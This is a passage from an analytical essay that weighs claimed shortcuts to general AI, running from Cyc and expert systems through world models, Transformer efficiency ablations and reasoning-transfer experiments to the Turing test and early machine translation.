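| 1991 | About 10 million facts, enough for Cyc to learn more readily by reading than from its staff | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | About a million statements entered by hand | From the mid-1990s |
| 2001 | 100 million statements, as much as a typical person knows | 2007 |

In 2001 he also expected that by 2011 Cyc would have learned everything humanity knew, and that it would then run its own experiments. By 2016 he was calling Cyc more or less done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's abilities, and described work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors could ask in ordinary English for patients who had a certain infection after a certain heart operation, and the system was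 supposed to explain why it had chosen each patient. But the project had to add new medical information and a new interface for this, as the builders of an ordinary expert system would have done.

Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* gives the fullest account of the outcome. Over 40 years, Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. It passed the thresholds of one million and ten million statements without starting to learn by itself, and it never reached 100 million. If defenders can always say that the true threshold is higher, no result would count against the theory.

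By Liu's figures, new statements in Cyc cost about $5 each from 1990 to 2010 and only about 70 cents after 2015. Cyc's existing knowledge may have made it easier to add more. A more ordinary explanation is that the later statements came mostly from customers' written business rules, which are much easier to translate into logic than the unwritten facts of everyday life. Costs also fall with practice in most industries. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the company kept most of its work secret and never tested Cyc on public benchmarks.

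The psychologist Gary Marcus defended Cyc after Lenat's death in 2023. Marcus considers it neither a success nor a failure, and points out that very few AI companies have lasted 40 years. He thinks Lenat was right to work on common sense, a problem that Lenat did not solve and the field still has to. Marcus also quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who says that companies now commonly use databases with a billion facts, but that Cyc can still express a wider range of human thoughts than any of them.

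Marcus was right that a general intelligence needs common sense, but if he meant that someone would have to write it down in logic, he was mistaken. In 1995 Lenat said that statistics about which words occur together could not determine who "they" were in his sentence about the police. Simple word counts can't, but language models trained on large amounts of text now handle such sentences routinely. They can still make odd mistakes, as Marcus emphasised with examples from 2023, but they gained far more common sense by predicting text than Cyc did in 40 years of manual work. This is strong evidence against Lenat's belief that there was no alternative to entering it by hand.

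Some researchers want to try again, this time as a community. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and 30 colleagues, including Forbus, write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge persists, and they want a research community to build it together. Such a resource could be valuable for checking facts or for reasoning that has to be exact, even if it is not a route to AGI.

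### The Fifth Generation and expert systems

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation funded Cyc for its first ten years. The United States formed this research consortium in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, announced in 1981. The project's planners hoped for machines that could converse, translate between languages and interpret pictures.

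The big idea was logic programming on parallel hardware. In logic programming, people supply facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's, it can derive that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The project aimed for up to a billion by dividing the work among many processors designed for the purpose.

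The Japanese government spent about 54 billion yen on the project, or roughly $400 million at the time. By 1992 its engineers had built working parallel machines, an operating system and programming languages. They had not built a computer that could converse like a person, and industry showed little interest in the hardware, partly because cheap general-purpose processors were improving quickly. The government gave the software away, and the research on parallel logic programming remained useful to specialists.

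Faster inference did not solve the combinatorial explosion that had stopped earlier programs, and it does not give a program the knowledge it is supposed to reason from. The project's failure is good evidence that fast logic was not a shortcut to general intelligence, though its engineers built much of what they set out to build.

Meanwhile, Western companies were spending heavily on expert systems, which followed rules that programmers gathered by interviewing specialists. According to figures Muehlhauser quotes from the same textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, saving an estimated $10 million a year. The systems could make absurd mistakes outside their speciality. Lenat's example was a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles if told about its reddish spots.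 Many of the companies that sold expert systems disappeared after the boom, but businesses still use them where rules are clear and stable.

People often describe the 1980s as the second time AI researchers promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them. Muehlhauser thinks this is mostly a mistake. He finds the evidence mixed, but suspects the excitement was mainly about useful narrow systems. A collection of published forecasts that he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also warning against exaggeration, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a public discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom. The commercial disappointment that followed is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts to AGI than people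 usually suppose, because few of those involved were promising one.

### World models

Several well-funded groups now say that language models lack some essential idea. The most prominent critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. He said in a September 2026 lecture in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

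His reason is that the physical world is much harder to predict than text. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he accepts that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since teenagers have spent years learning to see and move before their first lesson, but there is a real gap between what current systems can do with words and with objects.

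LeCun proposes to close the gap with world models, which predict what will happen next and how an action would change it. His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the list for another part, such as one hidden from it. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. The system doesn't predict each pixel, so it can ignore details such as the flicker of light on a cup when only the cup's position matters.

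If the encoder produced the same list for every video, the system's predictions would always be perfect, but it would have learned nothing. Designers therefore have to prevent this, for example by taking the target list from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

The best-known published result is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group developed at Meta. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes how the researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. To move an object, a robot using the model predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that should bring it closest to the goal. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. It also planned up to 30 times faster than a comparable Nvidia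 system that predicts in more visual detail.

That is real evidence that what a model learns by watching can carry over to acting, with very little practice on robots. But the tasks were simple, the laboratories were controlled, and a robot that fails one attempt in four is far less capable than a child. In a follow-up paper in October 2026, LeCun and colleagues propose a hierarchy of such models, in which the upper levels predict further ahead and set intermediate goals for the lower ones. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that other recent papers from his circle support JEPA's training target but show that current models are brittle.

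AMI Labs has $1.03 billion, but so far it has mainly plans. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, citing TechCrunch, reports that AMI Labs co-founder Michael Rabbat described the company as still researching and building, and gave no timetable for a product. LeCun considers the world model a large missing piece, but he doesn't claim that JEPA alone would be enough. His 2022 outline of an intelligent machine also includes a memory, a part that evaluates how good a situation is, and one that configures the others for each task.

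The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi agrees with LeCun about world models but disagrees about how to build them. In November 2026 it released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what may happen next. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 also predicts changes in an internal summary, but then reconstructs the visible scene so that people can compare the prediction with reality. LeCun's design deliberately omits that step. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, says that nobody learns to swim from theory alone, and calls PAN 2 a first step towards physical intelligence. The institute itself makes the claims of advanced benchmark results, but it has published the model and the code, so others can check them. If systems with and without reconstruction end up equally good,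 intelligence can't depend on that choice.

### Learning from experience, the cortex and memory

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks the missing idea is continual learning from experience. A language model learns mostly from what people have written, and its weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. Sutton wants a machine that acts, observes the results and keeps learning for as long as it runs. He and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a research plan for this in 2022. In 2025, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, predicted an "era of experience" in which such learning would matter far more than human data.

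His group's most solid published result appeared in Nature in 2024. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. On one series of image tasks, the networks eventually did no better than a network with a single layer. The researchers could prevent this by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. The result supports Sutton's claim that present methods are poorly suited to lifelong learning. It also suggests that a modest change to backpropagation might fix the problem, but it doesn't show that a machine with the fix would become generally intelligent.

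Jeff Hawkins, who co-wrote the 2017 theory of cortical columns, is basing his work on Mountcastle's idea of a common cortical algorithm. His Thousand Brains Project, which began in 2024, builds open-source software in which many similar modules each learn models of objects by moving a sensor over them. In a 2025 paper, his colleagues tested the software on 77 simulated household objects. The software learned quickly and with little computation, but recognising household objects is a narrow task, and neural networks have been good at it for years.

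Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, has raised far more money and published far less. He founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its funding reportedly totals $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In a 2025 interview, Sutskever said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people and that the field needed new research ideas as well as larger computers, but he did not disclose his own ideas.

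In August 2026, Gilad's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026) described a product that would overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a launch might be close. If these press reports are accurate, SSI is adding an important ability to language models rather than abandoning them. Long-term memory is a recognised weakness of current systems, so a good solution would be valuable, but nobody outside the company can yet judge whether it has one.

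The same is true of many of its competitors. Singh cites The Economist, which counted 29 new research companies that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

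## Experiments on single ideas and single training domains

An experiment that changes only a company's central idea can show how valuable that idea is, which the company's funding does not.

### Architecture and content

Hanson proposed a test that would vary a system's architecture separately from the effort its builders put into its content. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of private notes on AI debates, quotes him as defining content as a system's small, modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. In a medical expert system, for example, the rule that measles causes a rash is content, and the method of combining rules is architecture.

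Hanson told AI Impacts that a better architecture that improved performance by 10% would be well worth having but would make little difference to when human-level AI arrived. If an architecture could improve performance 10 or 100 times, he said, whoever found it could suddenly be far ahead of everyone else.

He expected a small effect. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 blog post, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He attributed most of the recent big successes to a better ability to combine many small contributions, and gave new architectures only a little credit. In a later post, *AI Architecture*, he allowed that better architectures had probably contributed substantially, though less than better hardware. Language models impressed him, but no more than the best new systems of each earlier decade had impressed people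 at the time.

Language models complicate the test, because people hand-code hardly any of their content. Issawiki raises the question of whether a simple learning algorithm that learns a great deal counts as architecture or as content. For the question of shortcuts, it makes sense to count whatever people have to invent as architecture and whatever the machine learns as content. An experimenter can then train different architectures on the same text and compare them.

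### From LSTMs to Transformers

Until 2017, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. That year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which can use every earlier word directly and learns which ones matter for predicting the next. Nearly all of today's leading language models are Transformers.

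In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT measured how much this change and others contributed to the efficiency of training language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better methods made this training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT group measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

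They began with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable values, changing one component at a time:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the network's values | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
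| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Any common schedule for shrinking the training steps | Any other | under 1.05 |

Even these gains overlap. Based on their separate results, the researchers would have expected reversing four of the newer choices at once to reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate what the modern engine contributes. Multiplying together the gains from separate papers is likely to exaggerate the total in the same way.

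The move from an LSTM to a Transformer was different because its benefit grew with the amount of compute. The researchers trained networks of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million adjustable values, on the same collection of web text. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a),

where C is the number of operations and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for an early one and 0.067 for an LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as everyone's computers grow.

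The exponents also determine how fast the LSTM falls behind. To match an LSTM that used C operations, a Transformer needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain is C divided by that number, so it grows as C^0.28. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 commentary on these experiments, gives gains of about 6 at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17. The gain thus grows about 4.7-fold for a hundredfold increase in compute, or roughly as the cube root of compute. The exponents in the revised paper give slightly slower growth.

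Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the 1.3 × 10^22 operations of a large training run in 2023 and account for a gain of 3,360 times since 2012. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 6,930. In the revised version, the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and all but one of the other changes they include contribute a combined factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a mistake about how to divide extra compute between network size and training text. Developers who followed a 2020 formula used ten times the compute to make a network about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

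Because these factors multiply, counting powers of ten is a fair way to divide the credit. Of the 3.5 powers of ten in total, the Transformer accounts for 72%, the corrected formula for 16% and the rest for 12%. This distribution is extremely lumpy, and closer to the kind that would favour a shortcut than Hanson expected. The Transformer is the best candidate yet for the large single innovation that he said could change his mind.

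The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the ranking, because the 2023 run was tens of thousands of times larger than any the researchers carried out. If the gap between the exponents for Transformers and LSTMs were 25% smaller, the total would be about 485, and if it were 25% larger, about 35,860, even if the curves still fitted the results at 10^16 operations. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them up. But in all of these variations, the Transformer and the corrected formula still account for most of the total.

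This evidence also supports Hanson's emphasis on hardware. Raw compute grew by about seven powers of ten over roughly the same period. If we add that to the efficiency gains, extra compute accounts for about two thirds of the total and the Transformer for about a quarter.

The comparison shows only that an LSTM designed before 2017 is a poor substitute for the Transformer, not that the Transformer is irreplaceable. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary, as an LSTM does, but learns what to keep in it. With up to about three billion adjustable values, it predicted text as well as Transformers of the same size or larger. If several designs do equally well, their success can't depend on the Transformer's particular way of looking back, though it might depend on something they all share.

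### Ideas that pay only at scale

At 2023 levels of compute, a Transformer needs less than 0.3% of the operations that an LSTM would need to reach the same loss. Researchers also no longer had to design a different kind of network for each language task. But someone who tried both designs on a small computer would have found only about an eightfold gain in efficiency, which is useful but hardly revolutionary. The idea became enormously valuable only after companies had built far larger computers and collected far more text. The Transformer is a shortcut in computing, but it doesn't reduce what a general intelligence has to know. It still has to learn geography and arithmetic from that text, just as an LSTM does.

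Byrnes, who thinks an undiscovered simple core explains human intelligence, draws a bolder lesson in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that the Transformer was one important idea and that researchers have probably improved the core learning algorithm less than tenfold since 2018. Much of the apparent progress since then, he thinks, came from the Transformer's advantage growing as developers used more computing power. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and only trained larger ones afterwards, a statistician comparing them with LSTMs would have reported better algorithms every year.

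Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better training text for 8. These figures are rough, and he says he has no experience of training language models. But they suggest that better training text contributes to the savings, a factor Gundlach and colleagues deliberately held fixed by training all their networks on the same text.

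Byrnes concludes that once researchers have the right idea, they quickly get close to the best results possible with the available data and hardware. He admits that one case is weak evidence. The Transformer fits his expectations in that its basic algorithm needed little refinement after 2017. But it is a bad precedent for the core of intelligence he expects, which would reach human level on a single graphics card. The Transformer's advantage was modest at that scale and became fully apparent only after years of growing budgets.

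Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that growing compute makes new ideas easier to find, because a benefit that is barely visible in a small experiment may be obvious in a large one. It estimates that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, so nobody with enough compute could have overlooked the Transformer for long. It also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may undervalue the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each word. They treat its benefit as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7 times and 20 times for large training runs and find that the gain keeps growing.

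A disappointing test on a small computer doesn't rule out an undiscovered principle, because the Transformer would have looked fairly ordinary in such a test too. A small success is also weak evidence that an idea will matter at scale, since most of the changes in the ablations gave the same modest benefit at every size tested.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, presented a small network that seemed to be an exception. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model had only 27 million adjustable values and was not pretrained on text. They based its design loosely on the brain and gave it two linked modules. One worked quickly on details, while the other updated more slowly and was supposed to plan.

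The team trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples each. They reported that it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the best route through 74.5% of large mazes, while the language models they tested solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%.

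ARC Prize, the organisation that runs this benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles in August 2025. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which was still remarkable for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

When they replaced the two modules with an untuned, ordinary Transformer of about the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original. Feeding the system's answer back into it for improvement mattered much more, though the original paper had hardly emphasised this step. One extra round raised the score by 13 points. Training on many rotated and recoloured versions of each puzzle was also essential.

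The testers also examined whether the model had learned a general skill. It had trained on example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, which the rules allowed, and on many other puzzles. When the testers trained it without the other puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model had therefore gained most of its ability by practising on examples from the puzzles it had to solve.

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further by replacing the two modules with a single network of about seven million values that repeatedly revised its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved 87% of the hard Sudokus. The original model's success evidently did not come from the hierarchy it was named after. Repeated revision may be a valuable idea, but these experiments showed its value only on puzzles with a strict form, and a network trained on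 Sudoku could not solve mazes.

### Code in the training text

AlphaZero trained a separate network for each board game, so it could not show whether practice at one game helps with another. Language models are better suited to that question because the same network can attempt any task that people can put into words.

Around 2022, many researchers suspected that program code taught language models to reason, since models trained on a lot of code seemed better at solving problems step by step. But those models usually differed in other ways too. For a fairer comparison, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on different proportions of code and ordinary text. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) reports that, compared with training on text alone, including code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and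 on factual knowledge by up to 4.2%. It also made the models 12 times better at programming, though the models trained without code could barely program.

Jackson Petty and colleagues found more mixed results the same year. Models trained on more code did better at mathematics and at tasks whose answers need a strict structure, but worse on some tests of grammar and of knowledge about the world. The effects were small, and the losses arose partly because a model with a fixed training budget saw less of everything else when it was given more code.

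### Training on mathematics

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, where a program can easily check the final answer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether the improvement carried over to other tasks, first by examining more than 20 published models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly on other tasks, though those trained by reinforcement learning did better there than those trained to imitate written solutions.

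Published models differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion values from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written, including its long chains of reasoning. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The scores are percentages:

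| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
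| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved every other score, which appears to support the transfer claim strongly. Huan and colleagues summarise the effect with a transferability index, the average relative improvement on other tests divided by the average relative improvement in mathematics. The index was about 80% for the other reasoning tests (science, programming, medicine and planning) and 29% for the rest.

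Those averages depend heavily on two tests with very low starting scores. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement in its group. Excluding the planning test lowers that group's index from about 80% to 15%, and excluding the questions about a passage lowers the other index from 29% to about 5%.

The planning score probably improved for reasons largely unrelated to mathematics. In its standard form, the planning test consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. The untrained model may often have failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program accepted. Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy to imitate short solutions without long reasoning. Its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, but its planning score rose to 69.3, higher than either other copy's. Because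 the index divides by the small gain in mathematics, it came to 741% for this copy, which doesn't mean the copy transferred mathematical skill nine times as well.

The remaining results still show some transfer. Reinforcement raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11, compared with 26 for mathematics. The gain was less than 3 points for medical examinations and less than 1 for following instructions. Transfer seems to weaken with distance from mathematics, since many science questions require calculation and programs require exact steps. Some of these gains may have come from answers that were only better formatted, so a better control would have been to reward another copy for something trivial, such as giving its answers in the right form.

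The copy that imitated long solutions became almost as good at mathematics as the one trained by reinforcement, but got worse at programming and at every test that required little reasoning. Huan and colleagues attribute this to larger changes inside the network. Their measurements only partly support this explanation, because on the tests that required little reasoning, the network changed almost as much after reinforcement (36.9) as after imitation (38.2). The scores may also exaggerate the damage. Recognising false statements is normally a yes-or-no task, and a copy that scores 2.3% on it has probably stopped answering in the expected form.

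The researchers also compared the words that each copy had become more likely to use. After reinforcement, these were mainly words that connect steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So", while after imitation they included many unrelated to the task. Reinforcement seems to have changed how the model works through a problem more than what it knows.

### Practice or new knowledge

If that is right, the training may mostly have taught the model to use abilities it already had. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it showed. Random rewards did little for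 models from other developers, so a finding about one family of models may not apply to others.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between more domains. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In a simulation problem, the model reads a short program and predicts its output, or finds an input that would produce a given output. In a table problem, it answers a question about one or more tables of data. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Some copies trained on a single domain until they stopped improving, and others trained on a mixture of all six.

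Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained only on another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those same tasks. Even training on writing programs did not meaningfully improve their ability to predict what programs do, although a human programmer would regard the two skills as closely related. The pattern was much the same in both sizes of model. Strict testing is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers used the version of each copy with the best average score over all the test tasks, which should favour broad improvement.

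Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics, programming and science. A little further training of any kind could therefore bring out abilities the models already had in those subjects. Pretraining had included far fewer logic puzzles and tables, so the models had to learn those skills directly. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the pretraining, and the domains differ in other ways, such as difficulty. But the explanation fits an experiment from earlier in 2025, in which Tian Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition more than doubled.

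This is a serious confound for the transfer claim. When practice at logic puzzles improves a model's mathematics, the model may have learned to check its work or think for longer, and so made better use of mathematics it had already learned from textbooks and web pages, rather than carried a skill from the puzzles to mathematics. Those habits are useful in several domains, which is also a real form of transfer, but they can't supply knowledge that the model never had. For a shortcut, transfer matters most in domains the machine has not already studied, and there the Guru experiment found little.

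Practice did help in unfamiliar domains when the models practised the right task. After training on the full Guru collection, the two models beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% on 17 tests. Given many attempts at hard logic puzzles, they also solved more than the original models could, which suggests that they had gained a new ability and not just become more reliable. Choosing harder problems improved a model within the domain it practised but reduced the benefit elsewhere. These results are closer to the long-route view, in which each kind of task needs its own practice, though one training method worked for all six domains.

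The experiments cover a limited range of conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that earlier studies of transfer, including these two, trained models in a single domain and without tools. A model that learns when to run a program or check a result while training on mathematics might be able to apply that skill in many other domains. The models were also small compared with those of the leading companies, and transfer might improve with size, as the Transformer's advantage did. Results were similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which gives no sign of such an improvement, but the larger size is less than five times the smaller.

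### Far transfer in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century. They distinguish near transfer, improvement on tasks much like the practised one, from far transfer, improvement on tasks that have little in common with it. In an experiment that Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon published in 1980, a student spent more than 230 hours practising the recall of digits. The number he could repeat after one hearing rose from about seven to 79, but his span for letters remained about six. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times, a method that didn't work for letters.

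Chess lessons seemed more promising, but their advantage almost disappeared when they were compared with other new activities. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies of chess lessons in a 2016 meta-analysis. On tests of school subjects and thinking skills, children who had taken the lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than other children, enough to move an average child ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. But most of the studies compared them with children who had no new activity, so the excitement of doing something new or the extra attention from adults could explain the difference.

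A large trial in England supports the sceptics. John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to give pupils about 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the others. Thirty hours is much less practice than a serious player gets, but strong players choose to play chess, so one can't tell from their abilities what chess has taught them.

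Exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, have a similar record. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on them in 2016. People improved at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but their reasoning, reading and arithmetic did not convincingly improve compared with people who had done other training. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues had found a small gain in reasoning from one popular exercise, and researchers still disagree about whether the choice of comparison groups explains it. In 2019, Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including memory exercises, video games, music and chess. After they allowed for weak comparison groups and unpublished failures, the average far transfer (improvement in skills unlike those trained) was about zero.

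These results count against the transfer claim for people, but the people studied could already reason well when the training began. After years of solving everyday problems, they may have had little to gain from a general habit such as checking an answer. A language model trained only to predict text may benefit much more from such habits, which could explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics improves its science scores when chess lessons hardly affect children's arithmetic.

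Schooling has much larger effects than any of these exercises. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob reviewed studies of more than 600,000 people, including some that measured the effect of raising the school-leaving age. They found that an additional year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. Even this may not be far transfer, since intelligence tests use reading, arithmetic and abstract classification, which schools teach. Schooling also covers many subjects over many years, so it is more like pretraining a language model on a broad collection of text than like taking chess lessons.

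## Language as a route to general intelligence

Schools teach almost every subject through language. The British mathematician Alan Turing relied on this in 1950 when he proposed conversation as a test of whether a machine could think.

### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample exchange, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, getting an answer 100 too low, as a person might.

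People who treat success in Turing's imitation game as proof of general intelligence are claiming that language can test for it. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. He didn't know whether language was the best place to start. Many people favoured something abstract such as chess, he wrote, while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He wanted researchers to try both.

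Language models can now win the game. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, people who had talked with GPT-4 for five minutes judged it human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, followed Turing's design more closely and had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at once. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* gives the results:

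| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without them | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without them | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast even without the instructions, since interrogators then chose correctly only 64% of the time, below his 70% mark. But ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords, missed that mark by only seven points and did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. The score therefore can't be a good measure of general intelligence. Bergen thinks it increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems, and says the best models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would. A panel of experts with a week to ask questions would be much harder to fool, but they would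 be testing medicine, law and chess separately.

### Early machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings, and six rules for choosing between translations and arranging the results. For instance, the stem "ugl-" can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or the one for "coal". The program used the ending to choose "angle" for "ugla" and "coal" for "uglya".

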